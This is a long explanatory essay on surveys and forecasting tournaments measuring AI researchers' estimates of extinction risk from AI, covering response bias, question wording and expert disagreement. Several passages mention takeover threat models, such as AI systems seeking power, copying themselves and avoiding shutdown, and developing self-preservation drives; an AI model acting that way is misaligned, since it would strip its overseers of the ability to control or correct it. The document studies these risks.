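The share of respondents who thought Russell's problem less valuable to work on now than other problems in AI fell from 63 per cent in 2016 to 30 per cent in 2023, according to AI Impacts. In 2023, 39 per cent thought it as valuable as other problems and 31 per cent thought it more valuable. The share who placed it among the field's most important problems rose from 5 to 13 per cent.

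This is the largest change in the survey series on any question about danger. Growing fear does not obviously explain it, because researchers' estimates of the probability of disaster had barely moved since 2016. They may have found the problem easier to work on once they had capable language models that did what people asked for but not what people wanted.

Respondents remained doubtful about other parts of the case. 29 per cent thought the argument for an intelligence explosion was probably right, the same share as in 2016. Grace's team also listed eleven traits and asked how likely it was that at least some leading AI systems would have each of them in 2043. The median answer was an even chance or better for every trait except "take actions to attain power", the one that matters most to Russell and Bostrom's argument about instrumental goals.

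Support for safety research was much broader. In 2023, 70 per cent of respondents wanted society to give it more priority, up from 49 per cent in 2016, and only 8 per cent wanted less. The survey defined it as any research aimed mainly at reducing the risks of AI, including work to make systems easier to understand and studies of extinction risk. Half the respondents saw a version that also listed work on biased systems as an example, but this made no difference to the result.

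Researchers did not agree about speed. Grace's team asked 675 of them which rate of progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future:

| Rate of progress | Share (%) |
|---|---|
| Much slower | 5 |
| Somewhat slower | 30 |
| Current speed | 27 |
| Somewhat faster | 23 |
| Much faster | 16 |

In 2023, 35 per cent of researchers preferred slower progress and slightly more preferred faster progress, so wanting more safety research did not usually go with wanting a slowdown. Opinion may have shifted since. In November 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. The two results are only roughly comparable, because a researcher might prefer slower progress without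 wanting anyone to impose it.

### Three per cent most worried

Only 3 per cent of AI researchers worry most about catastrophe, which may puzzle someone who has read that almost half see at least a 10 per cent chance of it. The 3 per cent figure comes from a survey that a team at University College London ran in June and July 2024 and first published in the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Visions, values, voices* (2025).

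For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) collected 43,325 recent papers in four AI-related categories of an online archive and emailed 99,516 of their authors, chosen at random. The sample was broader than Grace's, since it included scientists who apply AI in other fields and social scientists who study it. They report a response rate of 7.6 per cent, but this counts everyone who started the questionnaire. The 4,260 people in their analysis were 4.3 per cent of those emailed.

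One question was open-ended: "What one thing most worries you about AI?" A researcher sorted the 3,718 replies by hand. The most common worries were malicious use (10.6 per cent), misuse (9.9), misinformation (8.8) and jobs (7.1). Existential risk was the main worry for 3.4 per cent, or about 126 people.

Among related categories, alignment and control accounted for 4.0 per cent, advanced AI for 2.0, unspecified safety fears for 1.6 and human disempowerment for 1.0. Together with existential risk, these make up at most 12 per cent, because one reply could fall into as many as three categories. Fears about how people will use AI were much more common, with nearly 25 per cent mentioning malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use.

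These results are consistent with a median of 5 per cent, because the two surveys asked different questions. Grace asked researchers how likely a catastrophe was, while O'Donovan asked them to pick their single biggest worry. A researcher who sees a 5 per cent chance that AI destroys humanity, and is nearly certain that it will fill elections with fake videos, could answer "5" to Grace and "misinformation" to O'Donovan. If every researcher agreed with her, Grace would find a median of 5 per cent and O'Donovan would find that nobody was most worried about extinction.

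The two results are a little hard to reconcile. A 5 per cent chance of extinction is enormous, and anyone who multiplied the probability of each harm by the damage it would do would probably put extinction first. Researchers may not rank their worries this way, may care more about harms they can already see, or may not fully believe the probabilities they gave in Grace's survey. Neither survey shows which explanation is right.

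Grace's own data show the same pattern. Her team asked 1,345 respondents how much concern each of eleven scenarios deserved over the next thirty years, and 86 per cent thought the spread of false information deserved "substantial" or "extreme" concern. A catastrophe caused by a powerful AI with badly set goals ranked seventh by the number of people who chose "extreme". Even so, every scenario, including that one, got "substantial" or "extreme" from more than 30 per cent. When people could name only one fear, 3 per cent put this one first, but ten times that share considered it a serious concern when they could rate each danger separately.

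O’Donovan and colleagues thought that asking researchers for probabilities hid their uncertainty. They called the 3 per cent figure a corrective to the focus on speculative risks, and concluded that researchers tend to see AI as "normal technology". The figure is good evidence that extinction is not what most researchers think of first, but it cannot show that they consider extinction unlikely, because nobody asked them how likely it was.

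Fifty-one per cent of respondents agreed that AGI was inevitable. About 5 per cent of this group named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with about 1 per cent of those who disagreed. But those who agreed were also more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible.

### Changing who answers

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* cites a 2022 survey of computational linguists in which 36 per cent of 327 respondents agreed that AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war, and 64 per cent disagreed. This is compatible with Grace's results, since many people would not call a 5 per cent chance "plausible". The question also covered catastrophes short of extinction, because humanity could survive a nuclear war.

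People who work on existential risk give much higher figures. In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in that work, asked attendees to estimate the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Among the 59 who agreed to share their answers, the median was 25 per cent and the mean was 34 per cent. Nine people said 70 per cent or more. The lowest answer was 5 per cent, the same as the median in Grace's survey.

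Most of that gap probably comes from who attended. Like the people at the AGI conferences of 2012, the attendees had chosen the subject, so their median answer cannot be taken as the opinion of AI researchers in general.

They also differed in which outcome worried them. One put the chance of extinction below 10 per cent but saw a significant chance that people would permanently lose power, and added that such a future might not be bad. When the organisers asked where the field should put more effort, 43 of the 59 chose the risk that people would use AI to seize power. On balance, the 59 leaned slightly towards putting less effort into the risk that AI itself would take over.

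An audience at Harvard gave higher estimates still. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) adapted the first of Grace's direct questions for people attending an event on the subject. Before the event, their average estimate was 50.5 per cent, compared with 16.2 per cent among the AI researchers. The audience had chosen to attend, but not all of the difference comes from who they were, because they also picked from ranges where Grace's respondents typed a number, and they answered after more than two further years of AI progress. The means for Grace's four wordings varied much less, from 9 to 19 per cent.

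## How far the survey figures can be trusted

Critics have raised four main objections to these surveys. Most of the invited researchers never answered, the questions seemed to assume that AI is dangerous, small changes in wording can change the results a lot, and people who build AI have not been shown to be good at predicting its effects on the world. Katja Grace replies to nearly all of these objections in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, mostly using the 2023 round.

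### The people who did not answer

In 2023, 15 per cent of the researchers Grace's team could reach took part in the survey. At that rate, 1,000 invitations would bring 150 replies. On the question about long-run effects, 58 per cent of respondents, or 87 of the 150, gave at least a 5 per cent chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. The share of all 1,000 who see a risk that large could be anywhere from 9 per cent, if none of the 850 who didn't reply see one, to 94 per cent, if all of them do. We can't tell from the replies alone where in that range the true share lies, so we can't determine the median answer for everyone invited.

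For the median across all thousand researchers to be at least 5 per cent, 500 of them would have to give a figure that high. Only 87 of the 150 respondents (58 per cent) did, so 413 of the 850 researchers who did not reply (49 per cent) would have to do the same. The median would therefore fall below 5 per cent if those who did not reply were only a little less worried than those who did.

Only a much stronger response bias would make the worry rare. Even if researchers who see at least a 5 per cent chance of disaster were three times as likely to reply as everyone else, about 315 of the thousand invited, nearly a third, would hold that view. Of those 315, 87 (28 per cent) would have replied, compared with 63 (9 per cent) of the other 685.

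Grace points out that 15 per cent is a normal response rate for a survey this large. A review of 199 surveys found a median rate of 26 per cent, and predicted roughly 10 per cent for mailings to more than 20,000 people. This is a fair defence of how her team ran the survey, but many surveys with normal response rates are still biased.

Her better evidence is that the invitation did not mention risk, so most people could not have decided whether to take part because of the extinction questions. Also, of those who answered any question, 95 per cent reached the final page. AI Impacts calculates that the median would still be 5 per cent even if the few who quit or skipped a question were the least worried.

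Another group opened the survey, looked at some questions and left without answering any. Grace estimates that they were around 15 per cent of those who looked, or about 490 people. In the worst case, where all of them would have answered below 5 per cent, the share of respondents at 5 or above would drop from 58 to 49 per cent, just enough to move the median below 5 per cent. But they could see at most three pages, and only the third mentioned extinction, so many probably left before reaching it.

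Some people may have recognised Grace or her organisation and guessed what the survey would ask. In 2022 she tried invitations with the logos of Oxford, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, AI Impacts and others, and some with no logo. All drew similar responses, though she says this was not a careful experiment. She also reasoned that some groups, such as people in industry or those who had studied in America, should be more likely to recognise the names. Yet the median estimate was at least 5 per cent in both industry and universities, and in every region she checked. People who had studied in Asia gave higher estimates than others and were less likely to reply, so more replies from them would have raised the figures.

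Grace's most persuasive check uses a question about how much people had thought about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Those who chose "very little" or "a little" (the survey's example was that the subject had come up in conversation a few times) also gave a median of 5 per cent for extinction or permanent disempowerment. People who have barely considered a subject are unlikely to spend 15 minutes on a survey to promote a view about it, so campaigners did not produce the median. But this also means that many of the answers were first impressions.

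The check can't detect sceptics who didn't respond. In 2024 Grace let people who refused say why, and only 12 did. Two of them said they feared the consequences of such research, including that distant risks would get attention at the expense of present ones. Suppose a tenth of the researchers who didn't respond refused for reasons like these and would have answered below 5 per cent, while the rest resembled the respondents. The share answering 5 per cent or more would still be 53 per cent. With only 12 replies, though, the figure of a tenth is little more than a guess.

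Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored her invitation to the survey because she doesn't generally answer emails from strangers asking her to do more work, she told Scientific American for its article *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. She suspected that the respondents were therefore more junior than the field as a whole. The most-cited respondents gave much the same answers as the rest, which makes that possibility less worrying. She also noticed that the survey left out the main conferences on AI ethics. A higher response rate would not fix that omission, so the results are best read as the opinion of technical AI researchers.

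### Loaded questions

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions in 2023 and declined to take part. He told Scientific American that many of them came from "the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". To answer some of them, respondents had to assume that machines able to outperform people at every task will eventually exist, which not every researcher accepts. He thought almost any answer to such a question could be used to support an alarming conclusion.

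He was right about the question on long-run effects. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* prints the three direct questions about extinction, and none of them contains that assumption. Someone who sees an even chance that such machines will ever exist, and a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe if they do, should answer 10 per cent when told to assume the machines exist and about 5 per cent otherwise. If the assumption had inflated the results, the direct questions should therefore have produced lower figures, but their medians were the same or higher and their means were clearly higher.

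The comparison is imperfect, because the long-run question also made people divide 100 per cent among five outcomes, but the main result does not depend on the assumption Dietterich disliked.

His broader complaint is harder to answer, because asking for the probability of extinction suggests that extinction is worth considering. Grace's team reduced this effect a little by asking half the respondents about everyday dangers, such as misinformation and inequality, before mentioning extinction. University College London avoided the problem by asking an open-ended question. In response, 3 per cent said they worried most about existential risk, but the question didn't measure how likely respondents thought it was.

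Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the survey and regretted it. He objected that it invited "baseless speculation" without specifying how AI would cause extinction or what it would be able to do. AI Impacts accepts part of this criticism, since it isn't clear what respondents had in mind when they rated "extremely bad" outcomes, and some wrote in dangers other than extinction. The questions that ask about extinction directly also count permanent disempowerment. A headline that gives the researchers' estimate as "a 5 per cent chance of extinction" is therefore more specific than their answers.

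The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes a newer panel that was asked about a more tightly defined outcome, a catastrophe killing more than 10 per cent of the world's population. Everyone could agree on whether that had happened, but the definition includes disasters from which humanity would recover and leaves out a future in which nobody dies and people permanently lose control.

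Some critics attributed the survey's wording to AI Impacts' funding, some of which has come from organisations that promote effective altruism. This movement aims to do the most good possible with limited resources and has become increasingly concerned about AI. Grace replied that she had written one of the best pieces on the arguments against AI driving humanity extinct, and that funding for such work was easy to find without pleasing anybody. Readers can check the survey for slant without settling her motives, because the team registered its analysis plan in advance and published every question.

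### Tasks, occupations and dates

Forecasts of when human-level AI would arrive depended heavily on how the question was worded. In 2016 Grace's team asked some researchers when machines would be able to do every task, and the median answer gave a 50% chance within 40 years. The team asked other researchers first about several particular jobs and then about all human occupations, and this group's median was 90 years.

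AI Impacts found an even larger gap when it gave respondents a date and asked for the probability. The median probability within 20 years was 10 per cent for all tasks and 0.01 per cent for all occupations.

These answers are inconsistent. An occupation is made up of tasks, so once machines can do every task, they should be able to do every job. The gap remained in 2023, when the combined forecasts were 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations. Thinking about a surgeon or a lorry driver may have reminded respondents of practical obstacles, or they may have pictured companies actually replacing their staff, although they were told to ignore that. Only the question about tasks included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption, which could also explain some of the difference.

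Even reversing a question changes the result. In 2023, researchers who were given probabilities and asked when they would be reached gave answers that implied an even chance of human-level AI in 17 years, while the answers of those who were given years and asked for the probabilities implied 34 years. Grace's team doesn't know which format is more accurate, so it gives them equal weight, and the published date depends partly on that choice.

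By comparison, the extinction figures look steady across different wordings, since all four questions in 2023 had medians of 5 or 10 per cent. But all four required a percentage as the answer, so they don't show whether a different format would change the result.

### Percentages and odds

The most dramatic evidence about format comes from a study the Forecasting Research Institute published in 2023. Its respondents were 912 college graduates, not AI researchers. The institute had recruited them online to compare with the experts and superforecasters in a forecasting tournament. According to Williams, most were from Britain and the United States.

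When asked for a percentage, these graduates gave a median 2 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The institute then asked the same people again, this time showing them a list of events with their probabilities, such as a one in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and requesting an answer in the form "1 in X". The median answer was one in 30 million, about 600,000 times lower.

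In a world of 8 billion people, a 2 per cent chance of extinction amounts to 160 million expected deaths, and a one in 30 million chance amounts to about 270. The first risk would justify almost any safety budget, but the second would justify very little.

The institute had changed the format and the examples at the same time, so it is unclear which of them mattered. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Rodriguez and Harris (2024) asked Karger, the institute's research director, about the result. He thought many people don't know the difference between 2 per cent and one in 300,000. He recalled an interview in which Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist about AI and put the chance that it causes human extinction at around 15 per cent.

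Examples can make such estimates more accurate. Rodriguez first guessed that an American's chance of dying from a bee or wasp sting was below one in a million. After Karger mentioned the figure for lightning, Rodriguez raised the estimate to one in 70,000. The correct figure was about one in 50,000.

There is no known rate for human extinction by AI, so we can't check which of the graduates' answers was more accurate. The lower answer is also suspect, because when the institute removed the rarest event from its list, several people chose the lowest probability that remained. They may have meant only that the risk was very small.

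Grace doubts that AI researchers would behave like this. She argues that someone who believes the chance is one in a million and feels obliged to enter a whole number would write 0 or 1, not 5. However, the typical graduate wrote 2 and later settled on one in 30 million, which weakens this argument. Her better argument is that if 5 per cent means "almost nothing", it is hard to say what the many researchers who wrote 10, 30 or 50 meant. She adds that people who have thought a lot about the subject have had more chances to compare it with other rare events, and they give similar or somewhat higher numbers.

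Researchers are also more used to numbers than most people, so the effect is probably smaller among them. But even an effect a thousand times smaller would cut their estimates several hundredfold. When Karger spoke in 2024, the institute had not tried the odds format on experts or superforecasters. Giving it to a random half of the respondents in a future AI Impacts survey would be an easy way to measure the effect among researchers.

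### Building AI and predicting its effects

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* describes its respondents as "experts in AI research, not AI forecasting". Knowing how to train a neural network does little to help someone predict whether governments will regulate it, how companies will use it or how societies will cope. The survey also did not ask respondents to justify their estimates, and Dietterich doubted that most of them had done a careful risk analysis.

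Their long-range forecasts of AI's abilities have also been unstable. In 2022 the combined forecast gave an even chance that machines could take over every human occupation by 2164. Fourteen months later the date was 2116, or 48 years sooner. ChatGPT had come out in between, and new evidence is a good reason to change a forecast. But the dates for narrower tasks, such as folding laundry, moved earlier by only one year on average, and the dates for 11 of the 32 tasks in both surveys moved later. The distant dates seem much less stable than the near ones.

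People usually become good forecasters by finding out quickly when they were wrong, as weather forecasters do the next day. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) describes its subject as one with "slow accuracy feedback", and if humanity went extinct, nobody would be alive to check the forecasts.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* introduced a tournament in which the median superforecaster gave AI a 0.38 per cent chance of causing human extinction by 2100, against 3 per cent for the AI experts. Superforecasters have proved themselves on short-range questions, but nobody has a record of success with questions like this, so it would be premature to treat the superforecasters' figure as the correct one.

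Grace argues that the researchers' rough guesses are useful, though she does not claim they are reliable. The survey shows that some people who work in AI are worried about extinction, and it shows this whether the right number is 5 per cent or 2. She thinks this matters because people had often assumed or stated that nobody in the field was worried, which would be a good reason for everyone else to relax if it were true.

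She also argues that guessing is unavoidable. A government that speeds up or regulates a technology is already relying on a guess about the future, and the guesses of thousands of well-informed people are often better than unspoken ones. This is a reason to survey AI researchers, though not them alone.

### When agreement is not evidence

The average of many poor guesses can be quite accurate if the errors are independent, because guesses that are too high cancel out guesses that are too low. Averaging does not help much if everyone makes the same mistake.

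On 6 November 2026 Julian Kauk, a psychologist at the University of Jena, asked 241 language models from 33 developers one of Grace's direct extinction questions, word for word. The median answer, reported in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk 2026), was 10 per cent. Ninety per cent of the models' answers fell between 3.5 and 15.8 per cent, whereas 90 per cent of the AI researchers' answers fell between 0 and 70 per cent.

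Kauk concludes that the models' answers are not independent judgments. Companies train the models on much of the same text, which may well include Grace's question and its published results. Nearly a fifth of the models' explanations mentioned surveys, experts, forecasters or the like. If the answers came from 241 experts, the matter would look nearly settled, and Kauk warns that AI systems may convey a consensus that doesn't exist among people.

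A standard formula shows how little such agreement can be worth. If the errors of *n* guesses have an average correlation of *r* with one another, their average is about as informative as

*n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

independent guesses. With 241 models and a correlation of 0.5, the result is 2. (The correlation is invented, since nobody can measure these errors without knowing the right answer.)

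More expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave somewhat higher estimates. This might be because they understand the danger better, or only because they have learned more of what people have written about it. Kauk's data can't show which explanation is right.

The formula applies to people as well. AI researchers read many of the same papers and news. If their errors had a correlation of only 0.1, the 2,778 respondents of 2023 would be as informative as about ten independent guesses. A bigger survey measures researchers' beliefs more precisely, but it soon stops adding much to what we know about the danger.

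### What the figures can support

The survey's most secure result is that more than 1,500 published AI researchers gave at least a 5 per cent chance to an outcome as bad as extinction in 2023. That count holds whatever the people who didn't reply think. These researchers could have entered zero, as some respondents did. Serious concern about AI is therefore not confined to a few famous names or to people outside the field.

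Comparisons between survey estimates are more reliable than the estimates themselves. If a question's wording inflates the answers in the same way each time, the error largely cancels out when we compare one year with another, or researchers in industry with those in universities. The fall from 2022 to 2023 in the average estimated probability of an extremely bad outcome is therefore better evidence about researchers' opinions than either year's figure is about the risk.

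The figures are a poor basis for any calculation that depends on an accurate probability. Karger advises people who have to make a decision anyway to test it with different groups' estimates, such as 0.3 per cent and 3 per cent. If the decision stays the same, the disagreement doesn't matter to it, but if it changes, they should be much less confident. A modest research programme would probably be worthwhile at both estimates, while a policy that is worthwhile only above 2 per cent would be justified only at the higher one.

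Grace herself thinks it is often better to respond to the survey with urgent, more dedicated analysis than to act on its exact numbers. Dietterich, who refused to fill in the survey, wants someone to fund research that carefully assesses each risk and benefit.

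## Where the positions part, and what the evidence says

Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 99 per cent, while LeCun considers it effectively zero, according to Field (2025) in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) points out that there is no standard way to arrive at such a number, and people also disagree about what counts as doom. Since 2022 several research teams have tried to find out why people's estimates differ so much, in two cases by having them argue for weeks or months. The arguments changed few minds, but they showed that the two sides disagree less about whether very capable AI is coming than about how it will behave and whether people will be able to correct it.

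### What both sides accepted

In May 2015 Scott Alexander, who wrote the blog Slate Star Codex, complained that articles about "real" AI researchers dismissing the danger kept quoting the same few people, such as Ng and LeCun. His post *AI Researchers On AI Risk* lists ten living researchers, plus Turing and Good, who had taken superhuman AI or its dangers seriously. Richard Sutton, co-author of the most widely used textbook on reinforcement learning, had said such machines would not be under our control. Not everyone on the list was worried; the roboticist Hans Moravec welcomed the idea of robots as humanity's heirs.

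One reader objected that people who believe in superintelligence are more likely to go into AI, just as people who hope for life on Mars are more likely to become astrophysicists. Alexander replied that critics couldn't say this and also dismiss Hawking and Musk for not being AI researchers, because then there would be nobody left to trust. But both complaints could be true, in which case it is hard to find someone to trust.

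Alexander also argued that the two sides disagreed much less than the articles suggested. Sceptics kept saying that human-level AI was a long way off and that banning AI research would be idiotic, and the leaders of the worried side agreed. Both sides also thought a few bright people should start work on the problem. LeCun had said that even if an AI uprising was very unlikely and far off, "we still need to think about it". Horvitz had said that even a small chance justified some time and effort. In Alexander's view, the remaining disagreement was about when to start preparing, which depended mostly on whether AI might improve too abruptly for anyone to react.

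This was a fair account of LeCun and Horvitz, but not of Brooks, who thought the whole idea was dumb. Parts of it are also out of date. The agreement against bans had ended by 2025, when the Future of Life Institute called for a prohibition on superintelligence. Hinton and Bengio signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk but LeCun did not, as DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* reported.

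The broadest agreement of the period came from a conference in January 2017, when the Future of Life Institute brought more than 100 people to Asilomar, where AAAI's sceptical panel had met eight years earlier. *CSER at the Asilomar Beneficial AI 2017 Conference* (2017), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, describes the conference as a sequel to the Puerto Rico meeting. Participants drew up 23 principles, and 5,720 people have since signed them, including Musk, Hawking and 1,797 AI and robotics researchers.

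The 2015 letter did not mention extinction, but the Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) does. The 21st principle calls for planning against the risks of AI, "especially catastrophic or existential risks", and the 22nd for strict controls on systems that improve or copy themselves. Signers could still disagree widely about the risks, because the planning only has to be "commensurate with their expected impact", which requires nothing of someone who expects no impact. The 19th principle is more demanding for sceptics, because it states that, without a consensus, people should avoid strong assumptions about the upper limits of AI. The Stanford panel's remark about superhuman robots is one such assumption.

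### Four months of argument

The Forecasting Research Institute tried to get the two sides to converge in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. In the tournament, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts estimated a range of risks, discussed them in teams and wrote down their reasons. The institute offered prizes for persuasive explanations as well as accurate forecasts. It defined a "catastrophe" as the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years, and counted any fall in the population to below 5,000 as "extinction".

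The table gives the median forecasts for 2100, in per cent.

| Outcome by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction caused by AI | 3 | 0.38 |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 12 | 2.13 |
| Extinction from any cause | 6 | 1 |
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20 | 9 |

The 6 per cent covers all risks, including nuclear war and disease as well as AI. The first two rows give the views of about 30 AI specialists, while the last two include experts on the other risks. People who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for nuclear weapons and disease, so part of the disagreement may be about how fragile the world is.

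Forecasts for distant dates such as 2100 cannot be checked in time to award prizes, so the institute rewarded participants for correctly predicting what the others would say, hoping that people who did this well would also forecast accurately. The best fifth of superforecasters at this task put the chance of extinction from AI at 0.088 per cent, and the best five AI experts put it at 0.24 per cent. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, warns against reading too much into these figures. The superforecasters did better mainly because they were good at predicting one another, and they are a small group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts together.

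In a follow-up survey the institute asked participants to assume that AGI would exist by 2070. The superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225 per cent to 1, and the AI experts' rose from 2 to 6. The experts' figure had been nine times the superforecasters' and was still six times as high once everyone assumed the same date. Different expectations about when AGI will arrive therefore explain little of the gap. (The comparison is rough, because the follow-up question did not say that AI had to cause the extinction.)

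The groups agreed more about how to allocate resources. The institute asked how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the risks, and both groups gave AI the largest share. A superforecaster could think the danger was small but still neglected, much as Alexander had suggested in 2015.

Few participants changed their minds about the risks. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) say this would be puzzling if people had been weighing the evidence methodically, but less so if they were looking for support for what they already believed and felt freer to do so because nobody could prove them wrong for decades. The people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years, and they overestimated how worried everyone else was.

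Participants offered more mundane explanations in the discussion under the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement. They had communicated through written comments, mostly with anonymous teammates. One recalled that feedback often took more than a week to arrive, by which time they had forgotten the subject. About half the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. The tournament therefore shows that prizes and comment threads don't bring people's views closer together, but it doesn't rule out that other methods could.

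### Eleven against eleven

The Forecasting Research Institute tried a more intensive version in April and May 2023, with 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were not. Its 2024 report, *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, says that participants spent eight weeks reading, writing and talking on video calls. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median worried participant 31. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The worried participants were all experts. Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and others in the effective altruism movement had recommended them, so they do not represent AI researchers in general.

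The worried group's median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25 to 20 per cent, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent. The gap narrowed by about five percentage points, or a fifth, almost entirely because the worried group lowered its estimate, which was still more than 160 times the sceptics' at the end. Many participants said the arguments had not caused the changes in their forecasts.

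Lack of effort and misunderstanding do not explain the disagreement well. The participants had worked hard, and the institute judged that each group could summarise the other's arguments well, although one reader noticed that the sceptics' summary left out the first point on the worried group's own list, that humanity survives only if many things go right. Both groups also expected powerful AI. The sceptics gave a 90 per cent chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95 per cent of economically relevant fields, and the worried group gave 88 per cent.

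The two groups disagreed about what would follow. When the institute asked when AI would replace humans as the main force deciding what happens in the world, the worried group's median answer was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450. They also disagreed about how often AI systems would develop goals that might lead to extinction, how hard it would be for even an advanced AI to kill everyone, and how well society would respond to the danger.

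The two groups' forecasts were much closer over a thousand years. The sceptics gave a 30 per cent chance, and the worried group 40 per cent, that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being. These outcomes cover much more than extinction, so the sceptics' estimate doesn't mean that they agreed with Bostrom. But a sceptic could have been calm in 2023 because they expected a bad outcome only centuries later, which is a very different reason from expecting none.

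The groups also searched for questions whose answers, mostly due by 2030, would change their minds. One of the best was whether METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that AI could do things like copy itself without help and avoid shutdown. The institute estimated that the answer would narrow the 22.7-point gap by about 1.2 percentage points. Better scores on many tests of ability, or faster economic growth, would matter even less. Both groups said they would learn a lot from seeing whether their own peers changed their minds, which suggests that they relied on people they trusted as well as on the arguments.

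### Arguments with many steps

The worried participants were more willing to trust theoretical arguments with several steps, which the sceptics doubted were much use in predicting the future. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, whereas the worried group started from the extinction of many large mammals on most continents after humans arrived.

An example shows how much this matters. Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher, divided the argument for a disaster by 2070 into steps, and Hadshar reprints his probabilities for the first four:

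- It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that can plan and act strategically in the world: 65 per cent.
- There are strong incentives to build and use them: 80 per cent.
- It is much harder to build ones that never seek power in unintended ways than ones that do but still look attractive to use: 40 per cent.
- Some of them do seek power, and do enormous damage: 65 per cent.

Each figure assumes that the earlier steps have happened, so the probability of all four is

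0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 = 0.135,

or about 14 per cent. (His estimate for an existential catastrophe, which needs further steps, was 5 per cent.) If someone gives each of the four steps 80 per cent, the result is 41 per cent, and if someone gives each of them 30 per cent, it is less than 1. Neither person needs to find any single step absurd for their totals to differ fifty-fold.

The sceptics' distrust of long arguments is reasonable, since any step could be wrong. But a list of steps can also make a danger look too small, because it leaves out other routes to the same result. A reader of the institute's report added that the worried side has little choice but to argue this way, because anyone who predicts a break with history has to explain how it would happen, while sceptics can point out that nothing like it ever has.

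### Whether sceptics just haven't read the arguments

Severin Field tested a simpler explanation, that many sceptics don't know the arguments. Field emailed 1,090 people with experience in machine learning, mostly authors from the NeurIPS conference, and 111 responded. Two-thirds of the respondents were academics. A small group were safety researchers, most of whom came through the Cambridge fellowship that also supported Field's study.

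Only 21 per cent of respondents knew the term "instrumental convergence" fairly well or better, and 63 per cent had never heard of it or knew only the name. Yet 51 per cent agreed that sufficiently advanced AI would develop drives for self-preservation and control. Many therefore accepted the idea without knowing the specialist term for it.

Answers tended to cluster into two views. People who saw AI as a controllable tool thought that future systems would have no goals of their own, that people could always turn them off, and that talk of catastrophe was overblown. Others saw advanced AI as an agent that people might fail to control. But respondents did not divide neatly into two groups. Of those surveyed, 77 per cent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43 per cent thought such risks were generally overstated, so at least a fifth must have agreed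 with both statements.

Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it, but the data support this only weakly. People who knew the term "instrumental convergence" were less likely to call the risks overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5 per cent of the variation in answers. Causation could also run the other way, since people who are already worried have more reason to read about the subject.

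Field's own experiment also counts against the explanation. Each respondent read either one of three warnings about AI, including one by Russell, or an ordinary news article about AI. Opinions barely changed, and the differences between passages were not statistically significant. Each person read only one short passage, and only 87 people got that far, but explaining the argument to sceptics will probably change their minds slowly.

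An audience at Harvard was easier to persuade. In March 2026 Nate Soares, who runs MIRI, gave a 13-minute talk there. The physicist Greg Kestin then put counterarguments to him for 35 minutes, and questions followed. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, which they wrote together, compares the answers of 89 people before and after the event. The median estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from 50 to 70 per cent.

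The average rose less, from 50.5 to 56.9. People chose from ranges, so the median can jump by 20 points when a few of them move up one range. Of the 89 people, 54 gave the same answer both times, 29 gave a higher one and 6 gave a lower one. Of the 15 who said they had known a little about the subject, 9 raised their answer and none lowered it. Of the 10 who called themselves experts, none raised their answer and 2 lowered it.

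The poll shows that an evening's discussion can shift newcomers' views. It can't show whether discussion brings opponents closer to agreement, because most of these people already agreed at the start that the danger should be a global priority, and hardly any opponents took part. When researchers did bring opponents together, the gap between their views narrowed by a fifth at most.

### Timing

Time has settled more of the disagreement than argument has, at least about how fast AI would improve. In 2018 Ford asked his interviewees when there would be an even chance of AGI. Their answers ranged from 2029 (the inventor Ray Kurzweil) to 2200 (Brooks).

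AI has progressed in mathematics much faster than almost anyone forecast. According to *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, researchers in 2016 expected machines to match the best entrants in the Putnam, a contest for North American university students, in about 2050. They did not expect machines to routinely and independently prove new theorems good enough for the top journals until around 2060.

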